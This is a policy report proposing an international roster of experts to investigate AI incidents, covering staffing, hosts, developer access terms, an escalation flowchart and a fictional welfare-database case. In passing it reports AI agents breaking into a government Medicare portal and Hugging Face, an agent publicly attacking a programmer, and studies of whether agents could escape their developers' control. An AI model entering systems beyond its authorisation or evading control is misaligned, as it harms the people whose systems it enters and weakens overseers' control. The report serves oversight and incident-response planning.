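An agent that enters outside systems is only one kind of AI incident. Outside experts would do quite different work after a theft of model weights, during a criminal campaign, or after someone publishes a harmful model. The judgements in the table are rough because the last three rows are based on reasoning rather than cases.

| Event | Outside experts add much | They add little | They add nothing |
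|---|---|---|---|
| An agent enters outside systems | Reproducing the behaviour; checking the developer's account | Searching the developer's logs | Before anyone notices |
| Thieves take model weights | Recognising the stolen model elsewhere | Investigating the break-in | Getting the copies back |
| Criminals run a campaign with AI | Connecting cases in different countries | Tracing accounts the developer can already see | Making arrests |
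| Someone releases a harmful open model | Testing what it can do and which defences work | Getting websites to remove copies | Recalling it |

The theft of a model's weights is a computer break-in. The developer, its security contractors and its own government will want to handle it, and they have good reason to keep foreigners off a network whose most valuable files have just been stolen. Nobody needs to reproduce the model's behaviour, because the model didn't malfunction. Fixing the vulnerability prevents a second theft, but the thieves still have the weights.

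In a model theft, outside help becomes useful later and in other countries. If an unknown company starts selling a suspiciously good model, testers can put the same questions to it and to the original and compare the answers. The original's developer would probably be glad to give them access. Similar answers would suggest theft but wouldn't prove it, because a model trained on the original's answers may also resemble it. Governments that fear an attack with the stolen model also need to know what it can do, which testers could find out from the original.

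**Criminal campaigns.** *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) gives the example of a state that uses several accounts with one AI provider to run cyberattacks. The provider can read what those accounts asked for and close them. Each victim sees only its own intrusion, so ten hospitals in ten countries may not realise they have the same attacker. Experts who can see all ten cases could identify the shared attacker and send the provider one well-documented request.

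If the criminals run an open model on their own machines, there is no provider to ask. The evidence is then on whatever computers the police can seize, and a specialist can find out which model the criminals used, how they changed it and what they told it to do. The police will need a record of everyone who handled each computer, like the one OPCW kept for its samples in Salisbury. The specialist may have to come back a year later to testify, so her employer should know this before lending her.

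**Open models.** Raunak and Cihon also list the case of someone using another model's answers to train an "uncensored" model that no longer refuses dangerous requests. Once such a model is public, people around the world will keep copies on their own computers. Hosting sites can delete the files, but that will deter few people other than casual users.

Any laboratory can download the model, though, and test it the same day without asking its developer, so this is the only AI incident in which investigators get something like a blood sample. Laboratories in several countries could split the tests and compare results daily, as the SARS network did. They would test what the model can do and which weaknesses it exploits, so that hospitals and power companies can fix those first. A finding that the model is less dangerous than people feared would also be valuable.

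### The guidance that exists

The Coalition for Secure AI's framework is useful on what to log and how to save it, but it is written for an organisation's own team. It divides responsibility between providers, who develop or host AI systems, and consumers, who build on or use them. Services Australia was neither, because it had not bought or used the agent that broke into its portal. It therefore had no contract under which to demand the logs.

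The US government's guidance is at an earlier stage. Its AI Action Plan told NIST to work with industry on including AI in the standards and equipment of incident response teams, including "fly-away kits" (equipment packed for travel). In May 2026, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) planned two workstreams, one on attacks against AI systems and the other on harm from misuse and malfunction. The Medicare breach doesn't fit neatly into either. The agent malfunctioned, which puts the case in the second workstream, but the agency needed help with a cyberattack. The first workstream covers attacks only on AI systems, and the system attacked here was an ordinary web portal.

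Two speakers at the NIST workshop think established incident response methods still apply to AI. Saul considers AI incident response the same planning cycle applied to new assets. Kyriakos Lambros of the security firm Zenity thinks the usual steps break down at particular points. For example, investigators may be unable to reconstruct what an agent did unless someone recorded, before the incident, the conditions needed to reproduce it.

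One difference is that AI incidents often have no attacker. Brennen cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents reported in the media, which found that 95% were unintentional. The figure predates today's agents and depends on what journalists chose to cover, but the Medicare breach was unintentional too. A response plan designed for hacking will have people looking for a culprit when they should be asking what the agent was trying to do.

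Brennen lists nine topics that an organisation's response policy should cover, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce an incident and how to track evidence. None of them covers developers in other countries or help from foreign experts, so a government that wanted such help would have to invent a procedure for requesting it during the emergency.

Prompt notification is the more urgent need. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told the NIST workshop that records of AI incidents rely on second-hand accounts, and recommended a federal database with mandatory disclosure. Stone wants disclosure to be a legal duty, and Australia is considering mandatory reporting, which OpenAI and Anthropic say they would welcome. If OpenAI had been obliged to report within three days of its discovery, Services Australia would have known in mid-August, almost four weeks earlier than it did, and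 a visiting team could not have saved it that much time.

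## Who could staff and host a roster of AI responders

Governments, universities and security firms employ plenty of the computer security specialists who would make up most of an AI response team. People who can find out why a model acted as it did are much scarcer. Many of them work for AI developers, and the independent ones are busy with other work.

### Where the people are

Most independent specialists work for evaluators, organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. One evaluator, METR, sent two people to OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face. Its website lists 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, in addition to its leaders.

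Few of those 25 could leave at short notice. Six METR employees have been working inside Anthropic since October 2026, and METR is planning two assessments at OpenAI. It also advises the European Commission's AI Office. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could escape their developers' control, and METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise late in the year. A roster could perhaps borrow two or three people from METR for a month. Apollo Research, another evaluator, has similar commitments and is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months.

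Government AI institutes also test models. Their staff are easier to lend in one respect, because governments already pay them and can agree between themselves to lend them. But an institute serves its own government first, and that government will want the staff at home if the same model is causing trouble there.

National cyber response teams could supply most of the security specialists. Many of them already know each other through FIRST, their international forum. Most would probably need training before they could test an AI model.

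Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, where the first computer emergency response team began, launched an AI Security Incident Response Team in August 2023. The team was fully operational two months later, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*. It combines network engineers, system administrators, machine learning practitioners and people who study attackers, under a leader who can explain technical findings to those affected. It can also call in university and industry specialists.

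Two of the team's leaders reported in 2024 that weaknesses in AI systems are cyber weaknesses, and that established procedures are a sound starting point. They also found that the complexity of AI systems made faults harder to diagnose, and the tools for finding weaknesses were not yet good enough. They wrote before AI agents began breaking into websites, so the team's mix of skills is probably a better guide for a roster than the detailed lessons. The team concentrates on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. A government on poor terms with the United States might not want the team's help.

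### Institutions, individuals and companies

GOARN admits only institutions, which has advantages for AI too. An employer can vouch for its staff, insure them and find a replacement if somebody falls ill. But independent evaluation organizations are so small that lending two people may stall a project, and some good candidates have left AI developers and now work for themselves. A roster could admit institutions and let each one sponsor a few outsiders it has vetted.

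Former employees of AI developers may still own shares in those companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A roster could apply the same test to every member before each mission.

GOARN's not-for-profit rule would deprive a roster of AI responders of valuable expertise. Keeping out AI developers may be right, but the rule would also exclude firms like those under contract to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve. Hugging Face would be ineligible too, although its staff have the rare experience of reconstructing an attack by AI agents.

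A roster that followed GOARN's rule would probably exclude more evaluators over time. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a commercial consultancy, each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building up independent evaluation, or at least $400 million a year combined. If they spend it, many of the field's evaluators may soon work for a company that the rule would exclude.

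Legal form is also a poor guide to independence. METR is a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from staff at the leading ones, but it uses a lot of free computing credits from them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would have to step aside. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time.

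The points about staffing and authority are hard to dispute. The point about social ties is fair, but applying an accountant's standard of independence to such a small field might leave hardly anyone to send. A more practical rule would require members to disclose their ties and every team to include people who have none, such as staff from another country's cyber response team.

The roster could then replace the not-for-profit rule with a check, for each incident, on whether the organisation has a stake in the developer involved. Accenture would have to stay out of an incident involving Anthropic, but it could help with another developer's model unless it also made money from installing that developer's products.

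Developers' employees are the hardest case. They probably have the most skill, but someone investigating her own employer has a conflict of interest, and an employee of a rival has a reason to find fault and a chance to learn trade secrets. Admitting them to a roster as full members would give developers a good excuse to refuse everyone access, but barring them completely would deprive investigators of the people who know how the model works.

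The sensible compromise is to use AI developers' engineers as advisers. Engineers at the developer involved could answer questions and run tests that the investigators design. Engineers at other developers could advise on methods without seeing confidential records. None of them should write or approve the findings.

### What evaluators have been able to negotiate

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. The agreements that followed show what terms a developer might give a roster of AI responders.

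Anthropic gave six visitors from METR company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company can require some redactions but cannot veto the visitors' conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

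A government deciding whether a power company may switch its AI agent back on needs the full incident report. The terms for an incident team should therefore let a few named officials in the requesting state read it, even if the public version leaves things out.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain publicly what limited its work as essential to the deal. Apollo cannot publish something an employee has told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also let Apollo report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

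Talking to employees is also difficult. If Apollo's team is contacted by someone OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

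Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of any of the contracts. Transluce's staff get six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models and many transcripts from earlier training and tests. OpenAI approves each person and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Disputes can go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

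Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, a restriction that would be very damaging in an incident. The Medicare case involved an internal agent, so a team working under the same terms might have found out why the agent broke in and been unable to tell the public.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't a precedent for an independent investigation.

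Even these terms are better than the ones OpenAI offered a year earlier. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), assessors then needed the company's written approval before publishing anything. The sample contract treated its own terms as confidential. Developers have evidently made concessions under public pressure, and several governments asking together could probably get more.

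Developers should agree to standard access terms and approve a pool of named investigators before an incident, mainly because negotiating access takes time. OpenAI took 65 days to get from Altman's promise to announcing the agreements, with no emergency under way. A team that started negotiating on the day of a power cut could easily spend its whole mission waiting for access. Objections to a particular investigator are also easier to judge before an incident, when the developer has nothing to hide.

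Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, but it fits the facts. Evaluators who already work inside a developer could also start helping an affected government on the first day. Their contracts would have to permit this, and whoever runs the roster should ask for that permission.

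### Pay, vetting and secrets

Under GOARN's system, the employer keeps paying experts' salaries while they are deployed. This should work for government institutes and national cyber response teams, but it is unlikely to work for security firms, and evaluators funded by donations may not be able to afford it either. A roster could pay these firms and evaluators a retainer in return for a guaranteed number of people.

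That money should not come directly from the developer under investigation. Anthropic concedes that independent evaluation has no settled funding system, but governments could pay, or developers could contribute to a common fund that the host controls. At the WHO pay rate used earlier for a P4 official, 12 full-time responders would cost about $2.1 million a year. The real cost would be higher, since AI specialists can earn far more at a developer.

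Vetting has to cover how responders handle confidential information as well as their skills. METR sorts information into six levels, as described in *How we protect confidential information* (2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

Attackers have already targeted evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March thieves stole a key to its paid access to public models and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, someone probed its systems and tried to reach internal data. METR believes neither attacker got anything sensitive. A roster's host would be an even more attractive target if it collected evidence from every mission, so it should keep little beyond names, skills and availability. The evidence can stay with the state or the developer.

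Requiring a government security clearance from everyone on the roster would be a mistake. Clearances can take months, and a country has little reason to trust one issued by an unfriendly government. A host could keep a small cleared group for incidents such as the theft of model weights. For everyone else, it could check identity and work history, ask employers about past misconduct and require a declaration of interests.

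That declaration should include any confidentiality agreements, so that the host knows about them before choosing a responder. OpenAI's 2025 contract treated the outputs of its unreleased models as confidential, so an evaluator bound by it might recognise a fault from earlier work and be unable to tell the ministry she is helping.

### How large the roster would need to be

Suppose three AI incidents happen at once and each needs a team of 12. Each team works for about four weeks and then hands over to a new one, with three rotations in all. That makes 108 people if nobody goes twice. If only one member in four is free to go, the roster needs 432 members:

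3 incidents × 12 people × 3 rotations × 4 = 432

These numbers are illustrative. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Members needed |
|---|---|
| Original example | 432 |
| One incident at a time | 144 |
| Five incidents at once | 720 |
| Teams of six | 216 |
| Teams of 20 | 720 |
| One rotation | 144 |
| Two rotations | 288 |
| One member in two is free | 216 |
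| One member in ten is free | 1,080 |
| Three incidents, each with three people and one rotation | 36 |

The last row uses the size of the outside team that investigated OpenAI's agents in 2026, which is a useful check on the original example. That example would have 36 people working at the same time, whereas GOARN has averaged 13. A roster of 432 is sized for a very bad year, and a new scheme could reasonably start with enough people for one incident.

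Availability is the most worrying assumption, because nobody can know it before the first few calls for help. Scheduling members in advance would make it more predictable. If each of the 432 members agreed to be on call for one set month a year, 36 would be ready in any given month, enough for three full teams. That commitment is half of what the CDC asks of its surge staff.

The total also doesn't show the shortage of AI specialists. If three people in each team of 12 needed to be able to reproduce a model's behaviour, the three incidents would require 27 such people over the three rotations. If one in four were available, the roster would have to include 108. METR's entire technical staff is less than a quarter of that. The other 324 members could be security specialists, who are much easier to find.

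The calculation fails if one incident hits every lender. If a fault in a model that companies use worldwide left only one member in 20 able to leave home, the roster of 432 would supply about 21 people. Supplying the original 108 would take a roster of 2,160, and far more than three governments would be asking for help. GOARN had the same problem during COVID-19.

But unlike an epidemic, a fault shared by every copy of a model needs to be explained only once. A central team of 12 could work with the developer to explain it while the other nine remotely helped governments apply the results. The roster should keep at least one such central team on retainer, free of national duties.

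### Possible hosts

The host would receive requests, keep the list of vetted people and give them contracts and insurance. Several organisations could share these tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, has the most relevant skills. Its members changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes after a meeting in San Diego. Britain coordinates the network, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

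The network completed its first guidance document, on how to test models and compare results, around the time of a 2026 meeting in Seoul. The guidance would help a response team whose members come from several countries, but the network does not send anyone to incidents. China and India are not members, and Kenya is the only African member.

Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* proposes a standing Rapid Response Network among the institutes of Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India, Canada and China. Members would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours whenever harm from an AI system crossed a border. Separate agreements between governments would require regulators to respond to each other's warnings as far as their own laws allowed.

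The case for this rests on an incident involving Grok, xAI's chatbot. In December 2025, Grok began producing thousands of sexualised images an hour of real people, including children, without their consent. Malaysia and Indonesia banned it, Britain opened an investigation, and French authorities raided the Paris offices of the social network X. Each government acted separately, and xAI blocked such images only where they were illegal.

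The Grok case is a good argument for coordinated pressure on a developer but a weaker one for a team of experts, because anyone could see what the chatbot was producing. The proposal also would not have helped with the Medicare breach before OpenAI sent its email. Still, a network that exchanged incident data every week would be a natural place to ask for specialists.

A UN agency could reach more states and would be more acceptable to those that distrust Western governments. It could also give experts contracts, insurance and legal protection, as WHO does for GOARN. The obvious candidate is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which already helps poorer countries set up cyber response teams. Few of its staff could judge whether a model's transcript was complete, so it would depend on outside experts even to screen applicants to the roster. WHO would suit incidents in hospitals,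 and GOARN's Western Pacific partners already want to strengthen cybersecurity. But WHO has no particular reason to handle a power cut.

Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed something like the IAEA for AI. A new agency would take years to negotiate, but the existing network of institutes could start much sooner.

Regional bodies could send people from nearby, as Uganda did for Congo's Ebola outbreak. Europe has an AI Office and contracts with security firms, although the office pays METR for technical help. Most other regions have fewer specialists in AI models. A regional body would probably work best by taking requests for help from small states, with access to a wider roster.

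A coalition of willing governments and companies could move faster. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed, so the coalition could test standard access terms with two developers whose agents have already caused incidents. China, the United States, Google and Meta did not sign.

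The United States leads a different coalition, Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. Ten governments signed its declaration on 15 November, according to IANS's *India, Australia sign AI security declaration amid growing competition over advanced tech* (2026). One of its five proposed areas of work is AI security and resilience. Pax Silica includes India, but a group built around trusted suppliers would have trouble persuading China's partners that its experts were neutral.

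FIRST has the widest practical network, with members in China, the United States and many poorer countries. But it has little experience of sending teams or testing models, and it cannot give anyone diplomatic protection. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime has a 24-hour contact network, but it serves only states that have joined the convention and handles only police cooperation.

| Host | Trust | Technical skill | Reach to poorer states | China and the United States |
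|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Good among members | Strong on models | Weak | United States only |
| ITU or another UN agency | Widest among governments | Weak on models | Strong | Both, in ITU |
| Regional body | Good among neighbours | Uneven | Strong in its own region | Usually neither |
| Paris Call signatories | Untested | Strong if the developers help | Weak | Neither government |
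| Pax Silica | Good among US partners | Strong | Weak | United States only |
| FIRST | Good among security teams | Strong on security, weak on models | Fairly strong | Teams from both |

The best starting point is probably a small office at one of the AI institutes, with model specialists from the network and security specialists from FIRST's member teams. It should accept requests from any state, because serving only the network's ten members would mostly help governments that already have experts. ITU could later take over contracts and take requests from states that would rather not approach Britain or the United States.

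This arrangement would leave out China at first, which is a serious gap because people in many countries use Chinese developers' models. A written agreement with a Chinese institute to exchange logs and test results would be a realistic first step, since neither side would have to let the other's experts into its networks.

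## How an AI assistance mission could run, step by step

An AI assistance mission could follow most of GOARN's procedure in nearly the same order. It would need one extra step, getting access to the developer's records and model, which has no equivalent in an outbreak. Help with saving the logs would also have to start before the paperwork is finished.

1. Trigger: the roster's office hears of an incident from a victim, a developer or an outside researcher, and puts a few members on standby.
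2. Request: an authorised official of the affected state asks for help or accepts an offer. Remote advice on saving evidence starts at once.
3. Terms of reference: the state and the office agree what the team should find out and who directs it.
4. Team selection: the office picks from members already on call, and the state can turn down any of them.
5. Access: the state opens its systems, and the developer provides its records and a way to run the model.
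6. Work: the team reconstructs what happened, tests the model and advises the officials who make the decisions.
7. Handover: a named local team takes over the tests and the unanswered questions.
8. Report: the state gets the full version, and other users of the model get a warning.
9. Closure: the office ends everyone's access once other users of the model have checked their own systems.

### Deciding when to act

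OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach four weeks before anyone in Australia did. The office should therefore accept reports from developers and researchers as well as governments, and it needs a rule for sorting them.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a rule, a flowchart of eight criteria with three possible results. "Escalate" means countries need to respond together, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

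| Criterion | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was an AI system a cause? | If not, discard |
| 2 | Do existing laws exclude this kind of use, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3 | Has a model given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, has someone taken a dangerous model's weights, or can the developer no longer stop the system? | If so, escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones? | If so, assess them together |
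| 5 | Has the harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | If so, escalate |
| 6 | Is harm spreading across borders? | Escalate or alert, depending on the details |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | If so, escalate |
| 8 | Did people narrowly avoid severe harm that could happen elsewhere? | If so, alert; otherwise discard |

Under criterion 4, incidents involving the same model count as related if they happen within about 30 days of each other. For similar behaviour in different models, the limit is about 90 days, because the connection takes longer to notice.

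Gomez and colleagues tried the flowchart on ten incidents. Five ended in escalation: a Chinese-linked spying campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool, Grok's sexualised images, psychological harm among chatbot users, a Russian influence campaign, and a Russian-linked effort to plant disinformation in AI training data. Two ended as alerts, one about a platform for AI agents that had left 1.5 million access tokens exposed and the other about an agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its code.

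The flowchart ruled out the other three: an alleged poison plot in India with no confirmed AI role, the Israeli military's targeting systems, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting. The targeting systems would have scored highest of the ten on severity, but existing laws exclude military use.

The test is weak evidence that other people would get the same results, because the flowchart's designers both chose and sorted the incidents. The designers also give two explanations for why Grok's images and the psychological harm escalated, although neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. In one place they say many small harms added up, and in another they attribute the escalation to the spread across borders.

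"Escalate" also doesn't mean "send a team". Visiting specialists could do little about Russian propaganda, for example. The roster's office should first ask whether the affected country can cope by itself, since that is what it most needs to know. Criterion 6 includes that question, but the answer plays no part in the written instructions.

### Waiting for proof of harm

The most useful part of the proposal is its warning about laws that require reporting only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Most of the EU AI Act's reporting categories also apply only after harm has occurred.

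The developer can see the theft but not what the thieves do with the model months later in another country. By the time someone proves the harm, it may be too late to prevent more. Health law handles this better because it requires countries to report even a single case of smallpox to WHO.

A roster should likewise accept a request without proof of damage, since a false alarm would take up a few hours of two responders' time. The request form should cover what staff saw and when, because a ministry will know that on the first day.

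The Medicare breach shows how much the flowchart depends on reporting. The breach alone might not have escalated, because nobody has found that the agent reached patient records. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within the next 30 days. If the two incidents had the same cause, they would form a cluster with victims in two countries, which should escalate under criterion 6. Only OpenAI could have made that connection in July, and it had not yet noticed the Medicare breach. Gomez and colleagues conclude that developers are unlikely to share such data unless the law requires it.

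### Three parties who can say no

GOARN needs consent from one government. An AI mission usually needs it from the developer as well, which holds the records and the model.

The developer's home state may need to agree too. Its export rules may cover the model, and if its armed forces use the same model, it won't want foreigners studying the weaknesses. A developer can also say it is waiting for its government while the government says the decision is up to the company. The office should send its request to both at the same time, so that neither can use the other as an excuse not to answer.

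The best remedy is an agreement that each developer signs once, in advance, with the office that runs the roster. The developer's home state would countersign, giving general permission for logs and tests. The developer would promise to keep a contact on duty at all hours, save records when asked, and admit named investigators within a day.

Developers may be more willing to sign just after an embarrassing incident. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) offers to help work out how developers and governments should "identify, disclose, and respond to" such behaviour. An agreement does nothing about developers that refuse to sign. Suing a developer that signs and then breaks its promise would take years, so the office should have the right to make a refusal public.

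Governments can also attach conditions to purchases or licences. A ministry that buys an AI agent can require the seller to keep full logs for a year and open them to investigators. It should apply the same rule to its contractors, who may install agents without telling anyone. But purchase conditions do not cover an agent that nobody in the country bought, like the one in the Medicare portal. A small country also has little bargaining power, because a developer can stop selling there. Several neighbouring countries would have more if they set the same conditions.

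The EU AI Act is stronger, since the European Commission can demand information from the makers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. But that information goes to EU regulators, who have to keep it confidential, and a ministry in Ghana has no right to it. The Act also exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, which could cover an internal agent.

Australia may create its own reporting duty. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that AI companies will have to disclose hacks. But the recommendation the government accepted is only that it should "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that there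 is no rule or start date yet. Under a reporting duty, a government would learn that something had happened but would not necessarily get the evidence.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which leave open what kind of incident the channel is for, who will run it and how fast anyone must answer. The American announcement calls them "SI incidents", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, super intelligence. The channel could be valuable if an AI agent from one country breaks into the other's systems and the intrusion looks like a military attack. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Other countries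 would have to ask Washington or Beijing to pass on a question through the channel.

A state outside the EU that has bought nothing from a developer therefore has no quick legal way to get the developer's records unless the developer has signed an access agreement. The state can ask the police in the developer's home country for them, but such requests often take months.

### How much access to give

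The team should start with the least access it needs to answer the question and ask for more if it gets stuck. The terms it asks for should depend on the decision officials have to make.

| Access | What the team can find out | Main risk | When to allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state's own logs | What the agent reached and changed | Leaks of personal data or passwords | Every mission |
| The developer's logs | What the agent read, planned and did | Leaks of trade secrets or other customers' data | Every mission, for the accounts involved |
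| Questions and tasks for the same model version | What brings the behaviour back | Criminals learning about a weakness | When someone must decide whether to use the agent again |
| Work on the weights, on the developer's machines | What happens inside the model | Leaks of how the developer builds models | When ordinary tests cannot explain the behaviour |
| A copy of the weights | The same, without the developer watching | Theft of the model | Almost never |

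Giving the team a copy of the weights would create the risk that criterion 3 treats as an emergency. Testing on the developer's machines is safer, and the developer can supply the computing power. The team should choose the tests and keep its own record of the results, so that the developer cannot quietly leave some out.

Ordinary tests need plenty of runs to catch an occasional fault. If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a fault that appears in 2% of runs, 150 clean runs would miss it about 5% of the time:

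(1 − 0.02)¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

For a fault that appears in 1% of runs, the team needs about 300 runs for the same confidence. An access agreement should state how many runs the team can have, because a term like "reasonable testing" could lead to a dispute over the bill.

### Terms, legal cover and evidence

The terms of reference can fit on two pages. They should list the questions to answer and the systems the team may access, name the official who can switch those systems off, and set an end date. They also need a rule on announcements. According to Information Age, Australian government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. The rule could give the state 72 hours to announce the incident first. After that, the team could warn other users of the model without the state's agreement, or sooner if those users were in immediate danger.

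The nuclear assistance treaty is a good model for liability between the host and its helpers. But a treaty between states would not stop the developer from suing an expert over a leaked trade secret, so the access agreement must also limit that risk.

Immunity matters less for remote experts than for those who travel. An expert working from her own office in Canada is in no danger of arrest by the state she is helping, but searching a foreign computer could break hacking laws in Canada or in the country where the computer is located. She therefore needs written permission from whoever controls each system before she starts. For experts who travel, immunity should cover their advice and notes but not copies of the host's data.

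The developer may fear spying as much as the host does, because a government could exaggerate or even stage an incident to get at a company's secrets. The office should therefore check that the incident really happened before it asks the developer to share any records. The experts can then see both sides' records, while the ministry sees the findings but never the developer's raw files.

Evidence may also have to stand up in court. When someone copies a log, the team should record its hash, a short code calculated from the contents that would change if even one letter did. The team should also record the name of everyone who opens the file, and leave a sealed copy with the state. It should then compare the developer's transcripts with the victim's logs, in case the agent altered its own records.

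Everyone should also agree on a time zone, because a mismatch of several hours could make an innocent login look like the start of an attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) dates the Medicare breach to 18 June, while Information Age dates it to 19 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

### An agent in a benefits system

The following case and its numbers are fictional. A middle-income country pays benefits to 900,000 households, and the next payments go out at nine on Friday morning.

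At nine on Tuesday morning (hour 0), a database administrator at the welfare ministry notices that 38,000 households were marked as duplicates overnight. The changes came from an account belonging to the ministry's payments contractor. The same account was used to write a file planning the next steps, so she suspects an AI agent. She calls the ministry's head of security, who brings in the national cyber response team.

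Their first idea is to restore Monday's backup, which would fix the list but could overwrite the evidence. They first copy the database and logs, then suspend the account, which takes until noon.

By hour 6, the contractor has admitted that its staff let an AI agent use the account to clear a backlog of address checks. The model behind the agent runs on a foreign developer's computers. The ministry's top civil servant, who has authority to ask for help, sends the roster's request form. A duty officer replies within 20 minutes and connects a forensic specialist and a model tester by video.

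The duty officer also calls the developer and its home state. At this point she asks the developer only to save the account's records. Saving them discloses nothing, so the engineer on duty can agree without waiting for a lawyer.

At hour 24, the office has a team of six. Four will work remotely, and two will travel because the law bars claimants' data from leaving the country. The ministry has turned down one candidate, who comes from a neighbour with which the country has a border dispute, and the office has found a replacement. The ministry and the office sign terms of reference under which the team must determine which records changed, why, and whether the contractor can safely use the agent again. The minister will decide what to pay on Friday.

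The developer agrees to open the records, and the contractor, its customer, consents. The transcript shows the contractor had told the agent to "remove repeated addresses". The agent treated families in the same apartment block as one household. The testers reproduce the mistake in a copy of the system filled with invented families.

By hour 72, the minister has to choose a payment list. She uses last month's, although it includes some people who have since died or moved away, because paying them by mistake is easier to correct than leaving 38,000 families without money. The contractor rewrites its instruction, and the testers begin 150 runs to see whether the mistake comes back.

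On day 14, the runs show no problems. The ministry lets the agent suggest changes but requires a person to approve them. The developer warns other customers that use agents for address checks. The visitors give their tests to the national cyber response team and go home, and the office closes the visitors' accounts.

In its report to the ministry, the team separates what it observed from what it inferred and states its confidence in each conclusion. If one expert disagrees, the report includes her view. Before the office closes the case, the developer must confirm that the other customers have checked their records. The contractor's own problem ended a week earlier, but another country may still be running the old instruction.

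### If the developer refuses

Suppose that at hour 24 the developer's lawyers refuse to share the transcript. They say it contains trade secrets and that releasing it might need an export licence.

If the developer refuses, the most urgent decision is unaffected. The minister can still pay everyone on Friday, because last month's list is in the ministry's own backup. The cyber response team can also find and reverse the agent's changes without the developer. But the refusal makes it much harder to tell why the agent behaved as it did.

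The office can then ask the contractor for its own session records, which it may be able to download as a paying customer. The office could also ask the AI institute in the developer's home state to put the team's questions to the company and pass on the answers. The testers could buy ordinary access to the model if the developer's terms allow such tests. Their results would be weaker evidence if the public version had changed since Monday night.

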